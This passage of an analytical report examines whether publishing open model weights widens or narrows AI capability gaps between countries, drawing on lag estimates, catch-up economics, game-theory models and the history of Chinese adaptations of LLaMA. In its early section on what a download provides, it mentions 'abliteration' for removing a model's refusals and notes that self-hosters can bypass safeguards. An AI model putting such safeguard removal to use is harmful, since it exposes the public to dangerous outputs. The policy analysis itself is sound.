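# Does openly releasing model weights narrow or widen international AI capability gaps?

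## Open weights, and how a gap between countries is measured

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, or not at all. At the end of 2026, the most capable public models are closed and American, while Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish most of the strongest open-weight ones. Because a published model is a set of files that can easily cross borders, governments, companies and researchers argue over whether a release benefits rival states, countries with no leading laboratory, or the developer's domestic ecosystem (the laboratories, companies, universities and public bodies of its home country).

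Much of that argument relies on figures such as "seven months behind". These are harder to interpret than they look, because they depend on the models chosen, the tests used, and the rule for comparing results.

### What a download gives and what it leaves out

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters, which start as random values. During training, a computer runs the model on huge quantities of text and later on practice tasks. After each batch, it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. The weights at the end of training make up the model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion of them, according to Michael Horowitz's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).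 At one byte each, they would take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without asking its developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, did this for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran the model on their own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. They can study how it works by measuring what happens between input and output. CAISI points out that they can also use "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. It warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves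 can get round its safeguards, however well those resist clever prompting.

Licences set legal limits on what people may do with open weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, lists DeepSeek-R1 as unrestricted, Meta's Llama 3.1 as restricted in use and Mistral Large 2 as non-commercial. But the files work equally well for someone who ignores the licence, and the developer cannot take back copies that have already been downloaded.

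A download usually lacks the training data and the training code. It also lacks unpublished know-how, such as which data mixtures failed and which settings made a long training run collapse. Developers' technical reports fill in some of this, but seldom all. A download also comes without the computing power a laboratory needs to train its next model (training compute) or to run an existing one (inference compute). Epoch AI's rough estimates put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about sixteen times that of DeepSeek-V3.2. Even a model's developer can run short of inference compute. Chris McGuire, in the same Council on Foreign Relations collection, cites DeepSeek's admission that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. How much a recipient gains from a release therefore depends on its absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge, which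 rests on earlier skills and investment.

A laboratory can also gain capabilities from a stronger model without obtaining its weights. In a process called distillation, the laboratory sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Nobody can prevent this if the stronger model is open. The owner of a closed model can ban suspicious accounts and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but customers still see the answers and can train on them.

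### The frontier gap and the deployment gap

The frontier gap is the difference in capability between the best models that two countries can build. People often state it as a lag, meaning how many months earlier the leader reached the follower's current level. A follower is a company or country that builds on what a leader has already shown or released, and a trailing model is one some months behind the best in existence. The deployment gap is the difference in how widely and productively two countries use AI.

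DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, affected the frontier gap and the deployment gap very differently. McGuire saw no evidence in it that Chinese firms were shrinking the American lead. Horowitz agreed about performance but thought the contest over adoption was more important, because V4 was open and at least four times cheaper than its American competitors. If a bank in Nairobi that could not afford the American services now runs V4 on rented servers, Kenya's deployment gap with the United States narrows a little. Its frontier gap stays the same, because the release alone does not enable a Kenyan laboratory to train such a model.

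Evidence on deployment is much thinner than evidence on the frontier, which has several competing measurements. For deployment, Horowitz relies on Chinese models having more downloads on Hugging Face than American ones, but a download count does not show whether anyone did useful work with the model.

### From test scores to months

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that they can score. A single benchmark measures progress poorly over several years because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100 percent, which hides real differences within each group. Researchers have also often tested different models on different benchmarks.

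Epoch AI deals with this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The technique, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the underlying formula:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

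Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability grows. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model should score 73 percent if it is one unit above the difficulty, 88 percent if it is two units above, and more than 99 percent if it is five units above, where any better model would score almost the same. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores, which in the paper meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. If models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another, A and C can be compared through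 B.

All this assumes that one number can represent a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this is false but assume it for simplicity. In their results, for example, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall number predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involved images.

Once every model is scored on one scale, an analyst can measure the lag on a given day by finding the last day on which the leader's best model scored no higher than the follower's current best, and counting the time since. Suppose the leader releases models scoring 140 on 1 January, 150 on 1 May and 158 on 1 September, and the follower releases one scoring 149 on 1 October. The leader's best was last at or below 149 on 30 April, so the lag is five months. If the analyst instead treats a one-point difference as a tie, which is reasonable when the scores carry error margins of several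 points, the same scores give a lag of one month, because the follower has matched the May model and the leader did not pull ahead again until September.

### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Besides Epoch AI, four parties have published figures that people quote. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro shortly after its release, and DeepSeek had already published its own estimate in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) examined the question for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* The newest figure comes from the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, who used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

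| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight model and best model overall, since January 2023 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US model, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the closed frontier | 3 to 6 months |
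| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed model, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Time for open models to match Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed model | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

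Some of the spread comes from comparing different pairs over different periods. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024, which lowers the average lag for open models but not for Chinese ones. China's average also includes the 14 months it took for a Chinese model to pass GPT-4, in May 2024. Since then the two comparisons have become nearly the same, because almost all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. In Raschka's data, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi.

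The rule for ties also affects the measured gap. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate recalculated the index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of those runs. Requiring a strictly higher score would have increased the estimated gap from four months to six. Epoch AI's comparison of China and the United States uses a much stricter test, with a tolerance of only one point, which probably explains part of the difference between the estimates of three and a half months and seven.

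Lags also grow between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, solely because time had passed. Measuring the lag on release day therefore always makes the follower look closer than averaging it over all days.

The widest disagreement is over DeepSeek V4 Pro, where the choice of tests matters most. CAISI notes that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model appears about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, it appears about level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 Pro trails American models by much less on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, than on PortBench, a private CAISI test that requires a model to rewrite software tools in another programming language. V4 Pro, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored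 90, 91 and 96 percent on GPQA-Diamond, and 44, 60 and 78 percent on PortBench. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

A developer can raise its score on a public benchmark by training on tasks similar to those in it, with little gain on anything else. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to think its own estimate of the lag is too short. Cloutier and colleagues, whose composite measure put Moonshot's Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Fable 5, say they still prefer Fable for their daily work. Developers' own results should therefore be interpreted with care. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 74.2 percent on a software-engineering benchmark, against 74.0 for Anthropic's Opus 5, but this result alone doesn't show how the two models compare on other tasks.

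CAISI's figure has its own weaknesses. The centre belongs to one of the two rival governments, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. It also gives a fifth of the weight to cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag than the general indices show. However, CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check that a faulty installation was not lowering the model's performance. CAISI's longer figure is the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work. DeepSeek was, if anything, candid in putting the gap at "3 to 6 months", since its charts suggest a shorter one.

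The choice of measure can reverse the answer to whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. They measure the time from the appearance of a new kind of closed model until an open one matches it, however far the frontier has moved by then, and the pattern rests on three eras. Epoch AI's figure, by contrast, rose slightly, from three months to four. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the falling trend on one Artificial Analysis index and projected a lag of zero on that date. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka used another Artificial Analysis index and measured a lag of 93 days.

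Press reports often use measures that do not convert into months. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model "all but erased" the American lead, based on a ranking for front-end coding. Raschka's method puts K3 95 days behind, and the same month British and American government testers, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed it far below the frontier in cyber capabilities. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave the gap as about 3 percent. A percentage gap means little on a scale such as the ECI, whose absolute values have no meaning by themselves. Adding 100 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage but leave the order and the dates unchanged.

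Measuring the gap in months also has a limitation, because it doesn't account for how fast models are improving. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower stays four months behind, the difference in what their models can do doubles.

All of these figures also count from the date the public could first use a model. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 had finished training 218 days before its release. Leading laboratories also sometimes keep their strongest models to themselves. Taken together, the evidence puts the best open-weight models of late 2026 about three months behind the best public closed models on familiar tests, and probably closer to six months behind on unfamiliar ones. They are further behind the models that American laboratories run internally, but outsiders cannot measure how much further.

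### What would have happened without the release

A lag records where two countries stand. It does not reveal what the publication of weights contributed to their standing there. For that one needs a second number, the lag that would have existed if the developer had kept the weights private:

effect of a release = lag without the release − lag with the release

A positive result means that the release narrowed the gap, and a negative result means that it widened it. Nobody can observe the first term, the gap without the release, so it has to come from an argument about what the recipient would otherwise have had through its own research, distillation, theft or another country's release.

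On 3 December 2026, the best available weights a company could run were those of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier by Raschka's index. Without Kimi, the company could have used Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Moonshot's release therefore reduced the company's lag by at most 84 days, and by less if another Chinese model lay between the two. This rough estimate assumes that Amazon would have built Ergo just as well if Moonshot had published nothing. Crediting Kimi with the whole difference between having no model and having a nearly leading one would greatly overstate its effect.

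Chinese laboratories cannot have come within months of the leading American models by downloading them, because those models are closed. They may have learned from older American releases and from published research, and they have done a great deal of original engineering. McGuire reports that American officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and that the White House accuses Chinese firms of distilling American models on a large scale. If these claims are true, closed weights did not stop China from benefiting from American technology in other ways, and Chinese research deserves less of the credit. A seven-month gap is consistent with the claims being true or false. It is also consistent with export controls on chips having had a large or small effect, although McGuire credits them with helping to produce the American lead.

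Measuring the gap also requires counting what the leading country gains from a release. A release creates spillovers, which are benefits of one party's research to others who did not fund it, and these reach every country at once. If a download saves a Chinese laboratory and its American competitor two months of work each, both are better off and the gap between them is unchanged. The gap can widen if the American competitor has more chips and engineers to exploit what it learns.

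Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so the evidence has to come from facts about each laboratory: whether it built its model directly on the downloaded weights, which other models of similar quality it could have used that month, whether it had the chips and staff to train its own, and whether its rate of progress changed after the release.

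## What earlier research says about followers catching up

Economists and historians were studying how poorer countries and weaker firms catch up with leaders long before open-weight language models existed. Their work helps us judge how a follower would have fared without a release, which nobody can observe. It also explains why two followers that receive the same weights can end up in very different positions.

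### Why being behind helps only some followers

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in 1962 that a country that industrialises late can grow faster than earlier industrialisers did, because it can adopt machines and methods that took them decades to develop. It still needs the money and organisation to use them, which large investment banks supplied in nineteenth-century Germany and the state supplied in Russia.

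Moses Abramovitz argued in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986) that a country catches up quickly when it is behind in technology but already has "social capability", by which he meant education, experience of running large organisations, and working financial and political institutions. Countries that also lack social capability tend to stay behind. Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew how to measure it. This is a serious weakness, because a historian can explain any failure to catch up by saying afterwards that the country must have lacked social capability.

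Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, applied a similar idea to companies. They coined the term for a firm's ability to use outside knowledge, and argued that this ability depends mainly on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Earlier studies had found that firms with their own research programmes make better use of outside information. Doing research therefore helps a firm understand other people's results as well as produce its own. For example, engineers who have trained a large model can read the technical report that comes with a release and spot methods that would fix problems they have already met. Those who have only paid for access to a model can run the new one, but they will struggle to tell which parts of the report matter.

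Cohen and Levinthal argued that spillovers, the benefits a company gets from its competitors' research, can lead it to spend more on its own research, because it needs that research to make use of theirs. The usual worry is that a company will instead cut its research if it can use its competitors' for free. They compared research spending, as a share of sales, with survey measures of conditions in different fields, and found that spillovers went together with higher spending. If the same holds for AI, releasing a model's weights could lead a foreign laboratory to invest more in research instead of relying only on the released model. But a correlation among companies is weak evidence about governments, which also have military and political reasons to fund research.

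Open weights also differ from most of the knowledge in these studies because they work as soon as someone installs them. A small company can run a model without understanding how its developer trained it. Absorptive capacity therefore probably matters less for the deployment gap than for the frontier gap, where a follower has to build the next model itself. It still matters for deployment, since an organisation has to connect the model to its own data, check its output and change how people work. According to theories of military adoption, armed forces also often have to reorganise before a new technology helps them.

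### The catch-up equation

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps put these ideas into an equation, which Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, later extended. It describes total factor productivity, which is how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If the leader's level is L and the follower's is F, then:

follower's growth = g + c(L/F − 1)

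Here g is the follower's growth from its own innovation, and c is how fast it adopts the leader's technology. Both rise with education. The term in brackets measures the leader's advantage. It is 0 when the two countries are equally productive and 1 when the leader is twice as productive. A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so it grows faster. The leader has nobody to copy, so it grows only through its own innovation.

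Suppose the leader's own growth is 0.12, or 12 percent a year, and the follower's is 0.02. (Real productivity grows much more slowly, but these numbers make the arithmetic easy.) To keep up, the follower must get the other 0.10 from copying. With c = 0.30, this happens when L/F − 1 equals one third, so the follower settles at 75 percent of the leader's level, whether it starts above or below that. With c = 0.05, copying supplies 0.10 only once the leader is three times as productive, so the follower settles at 33 percent.

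In this version, which economists call exponential, even a very slow learner eventually stops losing ground, because the contribution from copying has no upper limit. The alternative, called logistic, does have a limit:

follower's growth = g + c(1 − F/L)

The bracket now never exceeds 1, so copying adds at most c. With c = 0.30, the follower settles at 67 percent of the leader's level. With c = 0.05, copying adds at most 0.05, which is less than the 0.10 the follower needs to keep pace, so its level as a share of the leader's shrinks towards zero. Benhabib and Spiegel suggest that very distant technologies are harder to adopt, partly because the leader designs them for a country with more capital and more skilled workers.

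| Speed of learning (c) | Exponential: long-run share of leader's level | Logistic: long-run share of leader's level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.30 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.15 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 33% | Falls behind without limit |

The two equations give similar predictions for good learners but differ on whether poor learners keep up at all. Benhabib and Spiegel tested both on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, using a formula that includes each as a special case, and the logistic version fitted the data better. They estimated that in 1960 a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years, while most of those above it gained ground. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years because Americans had become better educated, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and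 Niger were still below it.

The 22 out of 27 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the threshold from the same growth records they compared it with. They say themselves that the comparison is not a formal test. Countries with more schooling also tend to have other things that help them grow, such as stable government. *Avoiding the Trap*, a later working paper from the Kiel Institute, describes the idea that diffusion is strongest at a medium distance as an artificial construction, and tries to derive the widening gap from theory instead. The evidence supports the general claim that some followers are too weak to benefit from a leader's progress, but it does not give a threshold that one could apply to AI.

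The equation is still useful for working out what a release could do. Suppose a release lifts a logistic follower with c = 0.30 from 67 to 90 percent of the leader's level overnight, and changes nothing else. At 90 percent, copying adds only 0.03 to the follower's annual growth rate, so it slips back to 74 percent after five years and 69 percent after ten. The benefit lasts only if new releases keep arriving. If the release instead helps the follower's engineers learn twice as fast, c rises to 0.60 and the follower settles at 83 percent. A weak follower whose c rises from 0.05 to 0.09 still falls behind, but more slowly.

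A release can help the leader too. Under the logistic equation, the follower's long-run share of the leader's level is:

1 − (leader's own growth − follower's own growth) / c

Suppose a release raises the follower's learning rate c by a tenth, from 0.30 to 0.33, but also speeds up innovation in the leading country, raising the leader's advantage in growth from its own innovation from 0.10 to 0.12. The follower's long-run share then drops from 67 to 64 percent, even though it is learning faster. In this model, a release narrows the gap in the long run only if it increases the follower's learning rate by a larger proportion than it increases the leader's advantage in innovation.

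These equations need a scale with a true zero, which the Epoch Capabilities Index lacks, so its scores cannot be used in them directly. A follower's level as a share of the leader's can be converted into a lag if the leader grows steadily. For example, if the leader grows 12 percent a year, a follower at 67 percent of the leader's level is about 3.4 years behind.

Benhabib and Spiegel also sketch how a country might divide its skilled people between copying and innovating. Under simple assumptions, it should have them all copy while it is far behind, then switch to innovation once it is close enough to the leader. The easier copying is, the closer it should get before switching. A government that follows this logic may therefore let its researchers adapt foreign models for longer, which brings quick gains but leaves the country with less experience of building its own.

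### Earlier arrival and unequal use

A published model reaches every country with an internet connection on the same day, but history suggests that early arrival does not ensure wide use. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies from the past two centuries, from steamships to the internet. For each country, they estimated how long each technology took to arrive after its invention and how intensively people used it in the long run. Delays in poor countries have shrunk towards those in rich ones, but the gap in how intensively they use a technology after it arrives has grown.

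In Comin and Mestieri's model of economic growth, these patterns account for 80 percent of the widening in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. That figure is an estimate that depends on the model, so it is less secure than the historical patterns themselves. The patterns correspond closely to the difference between publishing an AI model and having people use it productively. Open weights almost eliminate the delay before a model reaches a country, but they don't supply the servers, electricity and trained staff that determine how much the country uses it. The comparison with railways has limits, because each new line is expensive to build, while a copy of an AI model costs almost nothing. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument that national power depends more on how widely a country uses a general technology than on who invented it.

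Open-source software is a closer historical parallel, since anyone can copy and change it. *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* (2023), by Nataliya Langburd Wright, Frank Nagle and Shane Greenstein, compares how much people in each country took part in projects on GitHub, a website where programmers publish and collaborate on code, with the number of technology companies founded there in the following year. A country full of good programmers would probably have plenty of both even if neither caused the other, so the researchers used instrumental variables, a technique that isolates the variation in participation that comes from outside influences. They found that more participation led to more new companies, but that the effect added to a country's existing advantages rather than making up for a lack of them.

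The study's finding is encouraging for countries that already have programmers and investors, but much less so for those that don't. The study also concerns people who contribute to shared projects and learn from reviewing and correcting each other's code. Someone who downloads a finished model may learn far less, so the study gives stronger support to releases that lead people abroad to adapt and improve a model than to releases they merely use.

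### Who would have found a substitute anyway

What a recipient can do with a release depends on its skills, but the effect of the release also depends on what the recipient would have had without it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) provides a simple way to calculate this. In its model, a laboratory has built an AI system that could help both attackers and defenders of computer networks. If the laboratory withholds the weights, each group looks for a substitute. It may develop its own model, steal one, distil one, buy access through an intermediary or download one that someone else has published.

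Each group finds its substitute at a random time, with a constant average rate of λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, or six months for a rate of 2. The rates of separate routes add up, so if theft alone would produce a substitute at a rate of 0.3 and foreign releases alone at 0.4, the total rate is 0.7.

With a constant rate, the probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt). Let q be the amount of useful capability the model would give that group. Then:

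average gain from release, t years later = q × exp(−λt)

A group gains nearly all of q from the release if it has no other route, but almost nothing if it would almost certainly have found a substitute by then.

In Commey's illustration, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of just over a year, and defenders at a rate of 0.70, an average wait of about 17 months. After one year without a release, 39 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still have no substitute. Publishing the model therefore adds 0.39q to the attackers and 0.50q to the defenders, so withholding it would hold back the defenders more.

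That result assumes that the two groups can make equal use of the model. If the defenders can use only 78 percent as much of it as the attackers, the two gains are equal, and below that the attackers gain more. The break-even point falls as the horizon lengthens, to 61 percent over two years, because by then more of the attackers would have found a substitute. The formula does not always favour openness. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes slowly, at a rate of 0.2, and defenders quickly, at 1.5, so release adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders.

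A smaller gap between attackers and defenders doesn't mean that a release is a good idea either. Publication also helps casual criminals who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can recall the files. Commey included these harms, along with the benefits of wide access, in a larger simulation with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, giving selected defenders a head start before publication in 31 percent, keeping the model under the laboratory's control in 18 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. When Commey let the assumptions vary more widely, laboratory control came out best in 32 percent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, because nobody has measured most of the quantities involved.

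Commey compares attackers with defenders and treats a hostile state only as one possible attacker. Commey does not use the formula to compare whole countries, as the following example does. Suppose a rival with strong laboratories would match the model in six months on average, roughly the lag that CAISI measured for GLM-5.2. This gives the rival a rate of 2 per year, and after a year the release has added only 0.14q to what the rival would have had without it. Suppose a country with no leading laboratory has a rate of 0.70. It gains 0.50q if it can use the model as well as the rival can, and it gains more than the rival as long as it can make at least 27 percent as much use of the model. The rate of 2 is a guess, and Commey warns that the time between two release dates is not the same as the time a particular user needs to obtain a substitute.

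A more serious problem is that Commey assumes each group finds its substitute independently. This rules out events that help everyone at once, which are common between countries. When Moonshot publishes a Kimi model, a ministry in Nairobi can download it on the same day as a laboratory in California. If a country without a laboratory can rely on the rival to publish its models, it waits no longer for a substitute than the rival does. An earlier release by the leader then no longer gives the country without a laboratory the advantage it had in the example, and any difference in gains comes from how well each country can use the model. The formula therefore works best for a model that no one else is likely to publish soon.

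Commey also treats a substitute as either adequate or not. But a six-month-old model may be adequate for translating documents and useless for finding new flaws in software, so the same model can have a high q for one purpose and a low q for another.

One extension of the model brings back absorptive capacity by adding a delay between the release of weights and their effective use. If a country needs 14 months to buy servers and train staff, it has gained no capability from a release one year later, whatever its substitution rate. A rival whose engineers are running the released weights within a week benefits almost at once. The ranking of gains at one year can therefore be the reverse of what the substitution rates alone suggest.

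Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the weights takes nothing from that state, but it still deprives defenders at home of a tool. This is a strong argument against keeping a model private solely to hold back one capable rival. The argument fails if the rival's substitute is noticeably worse, or if the weights would save the rival computing power that it could spend on its next model.

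### Why a developer would publish, and what its rivals do next

The catch-up equation and Commey's formula both describe the effects of a release. Game theory, which studies decisions that depend on what others will do, can help explain why a release happens. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model a race between players that can be either companies or countries. Each player has a position, which measures its scientific progress. A player that publishes its AI model gains benefits from the wider community, such as corrections, improvements and a reputation that attracts good staff. Its rivals also gain, because they can study the model and build on it.

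Each player cares only about its distance from its best rival, so it publishes if it gains more from the community than its best rival gains from the release. Suppose the leader stands at 100 and the second player at 90, and publishing is worth 3 points to whoever does it. If the second player's release is worth 1 point to the leader, the second player moves to 93 and the leader to 101. The gap shrinks from 10 to 8, so the second player publishes. But if the leader's release is worth 8 points to the second player, the leader would move to 103 and the second player to 98. This would cut the lead from 10 to 5, so the leader doesn't publish.

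Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that players who are behind have more reason to publish, which fits the present split between open Chinese followers and closed American leaders. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), which models the choice of a single profit-seeking firm, similarly finds that the further a firm is ahead of the open alternatives, the more it gains from staying closed. As its lead grows, the firm may even want to make the open-source community less efficient, because this slows its rivals.

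The result depends on the assumption that leaders learn little from those behind them. Mladenovic and colleagues call this reasonable but offer no measurements. If the second player's release were worth 5 points to the leader, publishing would widen the gap between them, so the second player would stay closed. A trailing laboratory could easily discover a cheaper training method that a leader with more chips could exploit better.

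The model also assumes that every player knows in advance how much each release is worth to everyone, and that the gains from different releases add up. The second assumption fails when two open AI models are similar, since anyone who has studied one learns less from the other. The model leaves out revenue, as well as a government's wish to have foreign companies depend on its country's technology. A player also loses nothing by helping a weaker competitor, as long as that competitor doesn't become its best rival. In the example, the second player could lift the third from 70 to 85 without losing anything. The model therefore describes a contest for first place better than a market in which the third player could take customers from the second.

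The players' interests can also conflict with overall progress. The leader's release adds 3 points to its own position and 8 to the second player's. If it also added 20 to the third player's, the total gain would be 31 points, but the leader would still refuse to release because its lead would shrink. A policy intended to keep a country ahead can therefore slow research everywhere, including in that country.

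Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers what would happen if every laboratory published its findings immediately. In Gan's model, laboratories choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Going faster improves a laboratory's chance of winning the market but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would harm all of them. In an illustrative scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the top experts in every field. Under a common rule on research effort, they would take 69 months. If they all publish everything immediately, they slow to the same pace as under the rule, because none of them can get ahead.

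In this scenario, all the laboratories share one set of findings, so the frontier gap is zero by assumption. Gan points out that real releases come late, that laboratories keep some of their research private and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. A Chinese company that publishes finished weights while its American competitors publish nothing is in a different situation, because those competitors can use its work and still race to stay ahead of it.

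*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) bears on how that race might respond to open models. It uses weekly sales of 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models. A leading version's share of revenue fell by half within twelve weeks of its launch period and by 96 percent within a year. Newer versions from other companies took about four fifths of what it lost. OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than large companies with long contracts, so the decline is probably slower elsewhere. Even so, the figures suggest that an AI company gives up much less revenue by publishing a model's weights a few months after launch than by publishing them on the first day.

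Zhang and colleagues then use their estimates in a game between two equally strong developers. Every month, each decides whether to pay a fixed cost to release a new version or keep selling its old one. Customers can also use an open-weight model, and the better it is, the more customers the two developers lose to it. Neither developer chooses whether to publish its own weights. When a new version costs between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four to six a year and the lead passes back and forth. At 4 to 6 percent, each releases little more than one a year. Between 1 and 3 percent, the game has no stable solution of the kind Zhang and colleagues look for, because each developer's best reply keeps changing the other's.

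They also find that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations of capability between early 2024 and May 2026. At the rate the frontier was moving, the lag shrank from about nine months to four and a half, close to Epoch AI's estimate of four. In their model of the market, an improvement of that size in the open alternative would raise its share from 19 to 39 percent. If all the closed developers stopped improving their models while the open ones continued, each closed developer would lose its share at a rate of about 66 percent a year instead of 41.

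Zhang and colleagues also find that stronger rivals reduce the extra profit a developer earns from each improvement, which gives it less reason to invest. But better open models seem likely to force the leaders to work harder, which would help preserve the frontier gap. The paper's game cannot show which effect is larger, because it assumes that the research frontier advances at a fixed speed whatever the developers do.

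## Meta's Llama in Chinese laboratories and military research

The first large test of these ideas began in February 2023, when Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but about a week later someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. In July Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

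Chinese laboratories were in a hurry after two shocks in late 2022, described in *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). The US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips in October, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama. Some downloaded Meta's weights and trained them further, while others copied only the design and trained their own weights, which did not require downloading Meta's. Press coverage has sometimes confused the two approaches.

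### Reusing the weights

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger GPT-3. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023), the paper behind one of the best-known Chinese adaptations, gives this as the reason so many researchers adopted it. But LLaMA was poor at Chinese. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. LLaMA's list of 32,000 tokens included fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, so the model had to spell out most of the others as three or more separate bytes, which made Chinese text slow to process and hard to learn.

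The project's developers added about 20,000 Chinese tokens to LLaMA's token list, then continued the training on Chinese text and on example instructions paired with good answers. To save computing power, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a layer with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million weights, the correction might be the product of a 5,000-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-5,000 matrix, which together contain 80,000 numbers. Meta's terms barred the developers from redistributing LLaMA, so they published only their additions, which worked only for users who already had Meta's weights.

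Meta's released weights saved a research team the cost of training a model from scratch. Meta reported that training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA took about 135,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $270,000, too much for most university groups but very little for a large company.

### Reusing the design: 01.AI's Yi

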